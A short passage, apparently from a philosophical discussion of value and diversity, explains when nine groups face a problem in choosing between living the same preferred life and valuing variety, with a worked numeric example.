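The problem does not arise if groups already disagree about which life is best, because following their own preferences will produce variety. It also does not arise if they care too little about variety. If each additional kind of life were worth only a fifth of a point, the nine groups would score 98.8 by living differently, and they would rather all live the same way.
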